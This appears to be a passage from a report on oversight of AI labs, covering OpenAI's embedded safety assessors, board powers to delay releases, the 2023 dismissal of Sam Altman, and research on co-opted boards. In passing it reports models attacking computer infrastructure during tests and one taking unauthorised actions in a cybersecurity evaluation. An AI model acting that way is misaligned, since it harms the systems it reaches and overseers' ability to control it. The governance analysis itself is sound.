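On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, following a similar commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ten days later OpenAI published four areas for assessment and seven principles, which included time to fix problems before publication. Delaying publication makes sense when a report would expose a security flaw, but the directors' copy need not be delayed.

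On 16 November the company named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors' own announcements, and the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show that their access varies:

- Apollo Research is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
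- METR is to look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests of alignment.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work.

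This is less than Altman promised. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another.

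OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. Korbak and colleagues, whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in their October letter that they feared the company would use their departure to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. The work with METR has continued, and no public information links the limits on access to the dismissals.

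Transluce's agreement is the most useful for directors. It gives the SSC the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to the committee if OpenAI's managers don't resolve it. Transluce isn't allowed to publish results about models available only inside OpenAI, so the committee could learn things about them that the public can't. But OpenAI still approves the assessors and decides what they may see. The SSC would be in a stronger position if it made those decisions itself.

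Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Under their proposal, serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as the SSC or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A six-week pilot can't follow a problem that develops over a year, but OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Directors' own use of the models

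A director can check some claims without hiring anyone. One who has spent a few hours using a model before a launch meeting will ask better questions than one who has seen only a demonstration, which was all that the director Nathan Labenz approached about GPT-4 had seen. Directors should choose what to ask the model and use it without staff in the room.

A director who tries a model personally won't learn how often a rare failure happens, and may be using a different version from the one that causes concern. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would attack computer infrastructure during a test. The model's tendency to do so could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. A director who tried only the public product could therefore be reassured about a model that behaved very differently in the lab.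 Directors should ask for the version that staff use, and they or an adviser should pick a sample of raw records from internal tests to review.

### Why separate sources matter more than extra channels

The following example is invented. Suppose a board has three channels for learning about a safety problem. Management reports it with probability 0.5, an employee liaison hears of it with probability 0.3, and someone uses the hotline with probability 0.2. If the channels are independent, meaning that one channel's failure makes no other failure more likely, the board misses a problem only when all three fail:

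0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28

The board therefore learns of 72% of problems.

Now suppose that in 40% of cases a manager conceals the problem. Management doesn't report it, and the liaison doesn't hear of it because the manager steers the liaison towards other staff. The hotline still works 20% of the time. For management and the liaison to keep their overall rates of 0.5 and 0.3, they must do better in the remaining 60% of cases:

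- Management's rate without concealment is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.833.
- The liaison's rate without concealment is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.
- The board then misses 0.167 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.067 of the unconcealed problems and catches 0.933 of them.
- Unconcealed problems contribute 0.6 × 0.933 = 0.56 to the total.
- Concealed problems contribute 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

The total falls by just eight percentage points, to 64%, but the board now learns of only 20% of concealed problems, which are often the ones it most needs to hear about. It could not detect the drop from the channels' individual records, because each channel still catches the same share of problems as before.

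Suppose the board adds a fourth channel that catches 30% of problems. This could be a second liaison, whom managers can steer as they did the first, or an auditor who takes records directly from the company's systems and catches the same share of problems whether or not anyone is hiding something.

| Channels | All problems caught | Concealed problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| The original three | 64% | 20% |
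| With a second liaison | 66% | 20% |
| With an auditor | 75% | 44% |

The auditor and the second liaison have the same success rate, but the auditor helps much more because concealment that silences management does not also silence the auditor. An auditor who read only the documents managers handed over would lose most of this advantage. Real channels are never fully independent, so a board should ask who could silence each one and whether the same person could silence the others.

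### Secrecy and delay

Managers can reasonably object that every check gives more people access to valuable secrets and takes staff away from their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors, having them work on site under supervision, limiting what they can take away, and restricting which jobs they may take afterwards. On-site work can be safer than sending sensitive material to an assessor's own computers.

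Checks do slow people down. Nine OpenAI researchers made time for METR while the company was still responding to the incident. Agreeing terms in advance would spare both sides a negotiation during a crisis, and one member of staff could coordinate requests. But the incident itself also slowed people down. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company described significant costs and delays to its research. An earlier audit might not have prevented this, but the chance of preventing it would have justified a few days of researchers' time.

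Secrecy can justify removing technical details from a public report. It is a much weaker reason to remove them from the directors' copy, because directors already have a duty to keep the organisation's secrets.

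## Using the power to delay a release or remove the chief executive

Directors who confirm a worrying report must then decide how to respond. They can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did, but most safety problems call for one of their milder options.

### From a request for evidence to a dismissal

| Step | What it costs the board | What the board needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more evidence | Staff time and perhaps a few days | Notice of the launch and a list of the tests staff had planned |
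| Attach conditions | The work of checking that managers comply | A written condition that someone outside the product team can verify |
| Delay a release | Lost revenue, a possible lead for competitors and growing pressure to give way | Clear authority and a stated test for ending the delay |
| Restrict or replace an executive | A dispute with the chief executive and perhaps a resignation | A record of the problem and a deputy who can take over |
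| Dismiss the chief executive | Possible loss of staff, investors and the directors' own seats | Evidence that will persuade outsiders, a committed successor and a prepared explanation |

Managers can accept a request for evidence without losing face because nobody is being accused. The request can also become a delay in practice, as some of the SSC's requests for data did. Directors who keep asking questions without saying what answer would satisfy them will eventually annoy even cooperative managers.

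A board can give managers part of what they want by approving a release with conditions. For example, it might let the lab release a model to a few hundred vetted customers first, and to everyone else once an outside tester has tried and failed to get past the model's filters. Such a condition is worth very little if nobody checks whether the tester failed.

Restricting an executive works only if that person accepts the smaller role or someone else can do the job. On the day OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it also removed Greg Brockman as chair and director but wanted him to stay as president. He quit within hours, Daily Journal reported.

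OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but no public document gives it the power to remove an executive. Removal would require the full board.

### Releases and training runs that labs have held back

The cases below are the best-known public ones. The list is probably incomplete, because labs don't have to announce that they have delayed something.

| Date | What the lab held back | How long | Who decided, as far as is public |
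|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI: the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator | About nine months | OpenAI, with no published board decision |
| 2022–2023 | Anthropic: the first version of its Claude chatbot | Several months | Anthropic, with no published board decision |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: a model whose weights anyone could download | A few weeks | Altman announced it, citing extra safety tests |
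| By 2026 | OpenAI: two unnamed models | Not public | The SSC formally requested the delays |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI: some training, after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Altman described it, with no published board decision |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic: training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Anthropic, with no published board decision |
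| November 2026 | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Dario Amodei announced it, writing "we" |

The SSC's requests are the only cases here in which a delay publicly appears to have come from a board committee. Directors may have been involved in the other cases too, since a chief executive would normally discuss a costly pause with them. But managers seem to have wanted most of these delays, so outsiders can't treat them as evidence that boards will overrule managers.

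Even the SSC's record became public slowly. In November 2025 Zico Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, saying its proceedings were confidential. He disclosed the two requests only when he testified in 2026. Confidentiality helps managers speak frankly to the committee, and a company may not want competitors to know that a model has a flaw. But confidentiality also kept OpenAI's critics, and perhaps many of its staff, from knowing whether the committee had ever used its power.

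OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in summer 2026 after incidents. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic paused after two incidents of its own, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both pauses but told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the field needed predictable and verifiable slowdowns, "not just ad hoc decisions". A board can help make pauses predictable by agreeing in advance which events will stop a training run.

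Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the November delay was different because no incident had caused it. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. The company moved the start of training from November to January and said it would wait longer if progress fell short. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

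Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had reached a point in its normal cycle when it would have used its computers for something else anyway. Anthropic's directors could check this by comparing the delay with the training schedule from before the decision, but outsiders can't. Neither Amodei's quoted explanation nor the press coverage describes what role, if any, the directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust played in the delay.

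Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, especially as Anthropic had been on the stock market for only eleven days and rumours had spread over the weekend that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the rise shows that a delay does not always cause the immediate sell-off that a director might fear.

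### How OpenAI's board shrank to six

At the start of 2023 OpenAI's board had nine members. Three left during the year: Shivon Zilis; Reid Hoffman, a venture investor who wanted to avoid conflicts with his other AI investments; and Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for president. That left three directors who worked at OpenAI (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three who did not (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner).

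That November, The New York Times reported that the directors could not agree on replacements. The board had three insiders and three outsiders, so one new member could have settled most disputes. This made each candidate matter far more than usual.

The departures also made it possible to remove Altman. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been considering this for at least a year but thought it was not feasible. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* he agreed that he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". Removal required four of the six votes, and Sutskever and the three outside directors together had four.

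### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Altman objected, and Toner apologised to the board for not foreseeing how people would read the paper.

Altman then approached other directors one at a time about replacing her. According to The New Yorker, some of them compared notes and concluded that he had falsely told colleagues they supported her removal. The New York Times later identified McCauley as the director whose views he had misrepresented. A person familiar with Altman's thinking told The New Yorker that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board.

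Altman had some reason to think he could succeed in removing Toner. Sutskever testified that he had found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that at one point he had expressed support for removing her or asking her to leave. If Brockman agreed too, Altman needed one outside director for a majority, so what he told each director about the others mattered a great deal.

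The dispute gave Altman's critics a reason to act quickly. If Toner had left the board and an ally of Altman had replaced her, the critics could have counted on three votes at most.

### The executives' complaints

Besides the issue of Toner's seat, the directors had been receiving complaints from senior managers that autumn. Toner said two executives had described "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots (Tong, 2024, *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*).

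When the outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

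Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo about Altman came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo covered the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but Sutskever had not asked Jason Kwon, whose legal opinion was central to the dispute, and did not know whether the review had taken place. He also repeated claims that Altman and Brockman had been pushed out of earlier jobs without checking them with anyone who had been there. He told OpenAI's lawyer that it had not occurred to him to speak to the people he named.

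The accusations may still be true. Murati later gave sworn testimony about the safety review, and Khaleej Times reported that she also described Altman as "creating chaos". Sutskever told the lawyer that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". The memo suggested people to interview, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so.

### Five days in November 2023

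- **Friday 17 November:** D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner dismiss Altman and remove him from the board. Their statement says only that "he was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. Murati becomes interim chief executive.
- **Saturday 18 November:** Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, tells staff that the decision was not about "malfeasance" or OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. Investors plan to press for Altman's return.
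- **Sunday 19 November:** Altman and Brockman meet executives at OpenAI's offices. Murati and others ask the board to reinstate them. It appoints Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive instead.
- **Monday 20 November:** Microsoft announces that it has hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. OpenAI's staff sign a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigns.
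- **Tuesday 21 November:** The board agrees to rehire Altman. OpenAI announces this late at night in California, when it is already the 22nd on the east coast.

The directors gave almost no further explanation, reportedly for legal reasons. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, apparently had no useful warning. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) collected that weekend's press reports, including one in Forbes that investors hoped to enlist Microsoft in a campaign of lawsuits and withheld computing power. The Verge reported that by Saturday afternoon the directors had agreed in principle to resign, then hesitated.

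Executives also met the directors and argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible for a nonprofit with a safety mission, but it must have sounded terrible to employees whose jobs and savings were at risk.

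The directors also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and letting Anthropic take over. Sutskever said he opposed the idea and that his colleagues were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner denied arranging the call and wrote that Sutskever was wrong about the others' support. Both agree that the call took place, so the directors were looking for new leadership after dismissing the old.

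By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed the letter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Fan and Nguyen's lower figures give almost the same share. Gulf News reported that employees told the directors, "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI", and wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. They also asked for Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as independent directors, according to Mobile World Live's *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus*.

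Murati signed. So did Sutskever, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

### Who left and what WilmerHale found

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on the new board with Taylor and Summers. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not yet to the board.

Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale on 8 December, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the law firm's findings. WilmerHale found that:

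- a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman had caused the dismissal;
- the directors' public statement accurately described their decision and their reasons;
- the directors had not acted out of worry about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, its finances, how fast it was developing AI, or what it had told investors, customers and partners;
- the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns;
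- they had expected to ease management problems and had not foreseen that they would destabilise the company;
- they had acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale's "did not mandate" finding means only that the directors were not obliged to dismiss Altman. A board may still dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, and WilmerHale accepted that this board had the discretion to do so. Taylor told reporters that the directors had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Journalists sometimes treated the finding as a verdict that the directors had been wrong. Good Morning America, for example, reported that WilmerHale had found the removal "wasn't warranted".

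The finding about the inquiry is more damaging to the directors. Their November statement, quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, referred to "a deliberative review process by the board". They had not heard from Altman or, as far as Sutskever knew, from most of the witnesses in his memo, though they may have deliberated at length among themselves.

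On the same day, OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board and that Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, then the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart, would become directors. It also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline and new board committees. The Mendocino Voice reported that Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, later testified that she had worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

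### The accounts at the 2026 trial

Most of the people involved in Altman's dismissal testified under oath in Musk v. Altman. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that involved Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley described "repeated crisis events" stemming from his behaviour. She also said the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees after the dismissal and telling them "There's been an evil coup", though this was hearsay.

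Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers spent much of Altman's cross-examination on his credibility, including his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor has consistently relied on WilmerHale's conclusion that trust broke down.

Despite their public quarrel, Toner, McCauley and Taylor all say that the directors stopped trusting Altman. They disagree about whether he deserved that distrust, and about whether it can be separated from concerns about safety, given that the board depended on him for safety information.

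Sutskever's testimony shows that signing the staff letter did not necessarily mean having confidence in Altman. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he told the court that the memo's accusations had been his view at the time, but that he signed the letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Murati, who supplied the screenshots, had also wanted Altman to stay. In the 2024 podcast interview that Tong reported, Toner said staff backed Altman because they had heard that the company would collapse without him and, once his return looked likely, because they feared retaliation if they had not supported him. Toner was guessing at the motives of people who had demanded her resignation, but her first reason matches Sutskever's.

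The trial did not settle any of this, because the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk said he would appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

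### Was the board badly prepared?

Sutskever testified that the process had been "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". He had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way", but nearly all of them threatened to leave.

The directors had some reason to expect support from executives. Time magazine reported that senior leaders had brought them so many concerns that the directors expected a different response. They seem to have assumed that people who complained privately would support them publicly. Murati had complained about Altman, but within two days of accepting his job she was campaigning to reinstate him.

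Shear, her successor, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. This is the most damaging fact for the directors, because even though they had a 52-page memo, the person they had just chosen to run the company was not satisfied that they had a case.

The need for secrecy explains part of this. If a director had asked ten executives whether they would stay under a new chief executive, the director would soon have had to explain the question to Altman, who was already trying to replace Toner. But without telling many people, the directors could have written a detailed explanation of their decision, listed the people to call in the first hour, and found a successor and shown them the evidence. In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023), Patricia Lenkov, who runs an executive search firm, said OpenAI needed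 "not only a Plan B but a Plan C" for losing its chief executive. Many companies write such a plan every year, so a board that does the same won't reveal any intention to remove its chief executive.

### Did the staff act to protect their money?

OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. That was roughly three times its value earlier in the year. If OpenAI fell apart, the sale would not happen.

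Investors had the same worry. Fortune (2023) said Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive would lose the most if Altman stayed at Microsoft, because they could neither fund his new venture nor rely on the team he had left behind. The writer also understood that one of the venture firms had helped draft the staff letter, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

Money can't be the whole explanation. Employees who left for Microsoft would have put their OpenAI shares at risk, although Microsoft's technology chief said the company would match their pay. Signing made financial sense mainly for people who expected the board to give in. Sutskever said he was not concerned about losing his equity when he changed sides. His claim is open to doubt because he made it afterwards, and by the time of the trial he valued his stake at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported. But he had already risked that stake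 by voting to dismiss Altman.

Directors can't remove this interest, and it has grown. In May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and Brockman's stake alone was worth about $30 billion. But directors can choose when to act. A board that dismisses a chief executive weeks before a share sale should be able to tell staff on the first day that the sale will go ahead, which requires having spoken to the buyer first.

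### Did Microsoft's offer decide it?

Microsoft made the staff's threat to resign believable by offering all of them jobs with the same leaders. Hundreds of people rarely resign together, because each has to find a new job and can't be sure that the others will leave. The offer made signing the threat on Monday much less risky than resigning on Friday would have been.

The board was already in trouble before Microsoft's announcement. Brockman and several other important employees resigned on Friday. If The Verge was right, the directors nearly gave in on Saturday, two days before the announcement. By Sunday, Murati and other executives were asking for Altman back. Without Microsoft's offer, the directors might have held out longer, or more staff might have waited to see what Shear did. The directors would still have faced executives who refused to work with them.

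Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but OpenAI depended on it for money and computing power. Before acting, a board in that position should check what its contracts allow its largest partner to do, including whether the partner may hire its staff or withhold computing power. The directors could have told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, their reasons for removing Altman shortly before the announcement. He might have sided with Altman anyway, but he would have had less reason to treat the decision as a blunder he needed to fix.

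### Were the grounds too weak?

The directors' evidence was uneven. Several senior people had complained, and documents supported the memo, but much of the evidence came through Murati, and nobody asked Altman for his side. No single act would have justified the dismissal. A long pattern of small deceptions is a good reason to stop trusting someone, but it is difficult to explain publicly.

The staff revolted in November 2023 without seeing the board's grounds, so any weakness in those grounds can't directly explain the revolt. Employees had only one vague sentence from the board and Lightcap's assurance that the matter had nothing to do with safety. They might have reacted differently to a dated list of false statements, or they might have found it petty. The weakness would have mattered indirectly if the directors kept quiet because they doubted their evidence would persuade anyone, but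 nobody has shown that this was their reason.

Testing the evidence first would have helped in either case. If the directors had hired a law firm in October and interviewed the people named in the memo, they would have had either a stronger case or a reason for a milder step, such as requiring written confirmation from the DSB of every approval Altman reported and insisting on an independent chair in place of Brockman. But an inquiry would have been risky, because Altman might have heard of it and won the vote on Toner's seat before it finished. With only four votes and no way to replace one of them, the directors could not safely wait as long as a careful inquiry needed.

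## Why independent directors lose influence over time

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats within days of voting to dismiss Altman. More often, directors lose influence slowly while keeping their seats and formal powers. This slower sidelining is harder to notice because each step usually has an ordinary explanation.

### Less information for directors who interfere

If a manager briefs a director candidly and the director uses the briefing to hold up a launch, the manager has a reason to say less next time. Without lying, the manager can answer only the exact question asked, or talk privately to more sympathetic directors before a meeting. The signs are shorter papers, slower replies, or details that reach everyone except the director who objected, when these begin after the objection.

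Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, turned this problem into an economic model. Their board both advises the chief executive and monitors them, and events happen in this order:

1. The shareholders choose how independent the board will be.
2. The chief executive knows more than the directors and wants somewhat different projects from the ones that would suit shareholders. He or she decides whether to share that knowledge.
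3. The board decides how hard to monitor. Monitoring takes effort, which is more worthwhile when the directors know enough to make a good decision themselves.
4. If the monitoring succeeds, the board chooses the project. Otherwise the chief executive chooses, with whatever advice the board could give.

Sharing information gets the chief executive better advice but also a more active monitor. In simplified form, the chief executive shares when

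A > (q − p) × L

A is the value to the chief executive of the better advice, and L is the chief executive's loss if the board overrules a decision. An uninformed board overrules the decision with probability p, and an informed board with probability q. The numbers below are invented, with A = 10 and L = 50.

| Board | p | q | Expected cost of sharing | Chief executive's choice | Resulting chance of overruling |
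|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 5% | 15% | 5 | Shares | 15% |
| Strict | 10% | 40% | 15 | Withholds | 10% |
| Strict, with its own source of information | 25% | 40% | 7.5 | Shares | 40% |

The strict board overrules fewer decisions than the friendly one because the chief executive tells it nothing. If both boards knew the same things, the strict one would overrule more. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a management-friendly board can be best for shareholders.

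The last row goes beyond their model by giving the strict board an auditor who uncovers the truth half the time, whatever the chief executive says. Staying silent then protects the chief executive less, so the board's advice becomes worth the risk of sharing information. With these numbers, the chief executive will share only if the auditor succeeds more than a third of the time.

Adams and Ferreira also consider a dual system, in which one body advises the chief executive and another monitors. The chief executive can then speak freely to the advisers without strengthening the monitors. OpenAI has two boards but gets little of this benefit, because three of the SSC's five members also sit on the company's board and the other two are observers on it.

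### Where the model fits an AI lab badly

The model assumes that directors have useful advice to give. They often do on commercial questions, but few part-time directors can improve on the technical advice a lab's chief executive gets from staff. If the board's advice adds almost nothing, the chief executive has little reason to share information even with a mildly strict board. Directors with the expertise of Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano make the board's advice more useful, which is a reason to appoint technical directors in addition to their ability to spot a bad test.

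In the model, the chief executive also faces no direct penalty for withholding information from the board. A committee with an approval right can impose one by holding up a launch, but this does little about internal tests or security breaches that the directors don't know about.

The biggest difference is who bears the losses. Shareholders who choose a friendly board accept some bad projects in return for better advice, and they pay for the mistakes. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, its directors choose their own successors, and a dangerous model could harm people who have no say in how the lab is governed. The case for a friendly board therefore doesn't apply to a lab with a public mission, although the warning that a strict board may hear less still does.

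### Control of the agenda

Whoever sets the board's agenda influences how long directors spend on safety and whether they discuss a decision early enough to change it. An item at the end of a long meeting may get ten minutes. A launch is much harder to delay once the company has promised customers a date. Directors can watch for these problems by recording how much time each subject got and whether each decision was still open when they first discussed it.

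Some board matters are settled outside the boardroom. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker on an old pact in which Altman agreed to resign if two colleagues, one of them Greg Brockman, both thought it necessary. The directors were later alarmed to learn that their chief executive had in effect appointed his own "shadow board". Altman disputed that he had made the promise in exchange for the top job, and Brockman called the arrangement informal and "purely altruistic". Even so, choosing the chief executive is the board's most important task, and two employees had a private understanding about it without the directors' knowledge.

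### Appointments that favour the chief executive

A director may hesitate to challenge someone who helped choose them, even without any financial tie. When OpenAI's old board left in November 2023, it wanted successors who could oversee an independent inquiry into Altman. The New Yorker reported that Altman had texted Satya Nadella to propose "bret, larry summers, adam as the board and me as ceo", with Bret Taylor handling the investigation. Those three became the board, and Taylor and Summers ran the inquiry. Altman therefore had a say in who investigated him, which people rarely get, though the outgoing directors also had to agree to the new board, and one of its members, Adam D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss him.

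A board can spot this pattern by looking at who first suggested each new director and whether any candidate the chief executive disliked ever reached a vote.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) studied what happens as a board gains more directors who joined after the chief executive took office. It called these directors co-opted, whether or not they were formally independent. The data covered nearly 19,000 company-years from 1996 to 2010, for companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares. On an average board, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted.

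The main analysis compared each company with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between companies. It found that:

- **Dismissals:** Poor stock returns usually make a chief executive's dismissal more likely. When the co-opted share rose by one standard deviation, from 47% to 79%, this link weakened by almost two-thirds. On a fully co-opted board it nearly disappeared.
- **Pay:** The same rise in co-option went with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year. The pay did not become more closely tied to performance.
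- **Investment:** Capital spending was 3% higher, relative to the average. This result lost its statistical significance when the researchers controlled for industry instead of for each company.

Independent directors who joined before the chief executive were associated with stricter oversight, and those who joined afterwards with weaker oversight. The usual measure of board independence explained little of the variation in oversight.

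Co-option and pay might both rise for some third reason, such as a chief executive's success. To account for this, the researchers used a 2002 rule change, when the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added independent directors, who all joined under the current chief executive, so the rule made some boards more co-opted. The results mostly held up in this test.

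By the study's definition, only one of OpenAI's six directors in November 2023 was co-opted, because the others had joined by the time Altman became chief executive in 2019. At least nine of the Foundation's eleven directors (82%) are co-opted now, well above the study's average. However, the measure depends only on when directors joined, not on their views. The one co-opted director in 2023 was Toner, and those counted now include Christiano, who publicly criticised the industry's progress on safety on the day he joined.

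The study can't show how co-opted directors treat safety. The companies it covered had share prices that could be used to judge a chief executive, and it did not measure whether a board had missed a danger. It also counted every departure by a chief executive under 60 as forced, since companies often describe dismissals as voluntary. In their survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach caution more generally that how companies choose directors and what those directors then do are so closely connected that many studies describe both at once.

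Co-option may also have benefits. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found that co-option promoted innovation by making managers less afraid of losing their jobs over a risky project. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review, notes that a weak link between pay and performance can reflect either lax oversight or a sensible way to encourage long-term work. At a lab, job security could make it easier for a chief executive to delay a model, but also to release one too early.

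### Empty seats and observers

A seat can stay vacant without anyone deciding to leave it empty, so nobody has to defend the vacancy. After the departures of 2023, OpenAI's board deadlocked over replacements. A single departure would matter even more on a committee as small as the SSC. If Christiano left, three of the four remaining members would also be company directors.

OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it used more than ten months of that time. Qualified people without conflicts of interest are scarce, so a slow search is not suspicious in itself. But a vacancy with no deadline for filling it and no candidates under discussion is a sign of trouble.

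Observers can lose influence even if they attend every meeting and receive every paper. They have no vote, so the directors don't need to persuade them and can settle questions privately before the meeting. An observer who keeps hearing short discussions followed by unanimous votes has reason to suspect that the real debate happened elsewhere.

### Dependence on investors and staff

Directors with full legal control of a lab can still depend on other people's money and work. In November 2023, OpenAI's board came under pressure even from a shareholder in Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI. Two days after the board dismissed Altman, that shareholder, the investment firm Third Point, accused it of "stunningly poor governance", according to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*.

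Pressure from investors can also improve oversight. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) argues that co-opted boards protect managers from outside discipline by making hostile takeovers harder. Anthropic's founders have even stronger protection through their 50.1% vote. But investors mostly discipline managers for losing money, so they would have less reason to object if a lab made money by skipping tests.

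Employees can also act as a check on managers. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such case, using internal Slack messages. Staff pressure can work faster than a board vote, but in 2023 it worked against the board. Directors who rely on it can't be sure employees will favor caution next time, especially shortly before a share sale.

A board has become too dependent when it discusses how investors or staff will react to a delay before it asks whether the model is safe.

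### Fatigue

Questioning management is tiring, and directors do it on top of other jobs. Coles and colleagues quote the governance expert Nell Minow, who said that for directors, pushing a chief executive for answers "gets harder the longer they're on a board". This complicates their own finding that directors who joined before the chief executive seem to monitor best, because those directors have also served longest. A tired board asks the same question every quarter, gets the same incomplete answer and moves on. It may also renew the conditions on a model without checking whether managers met them.

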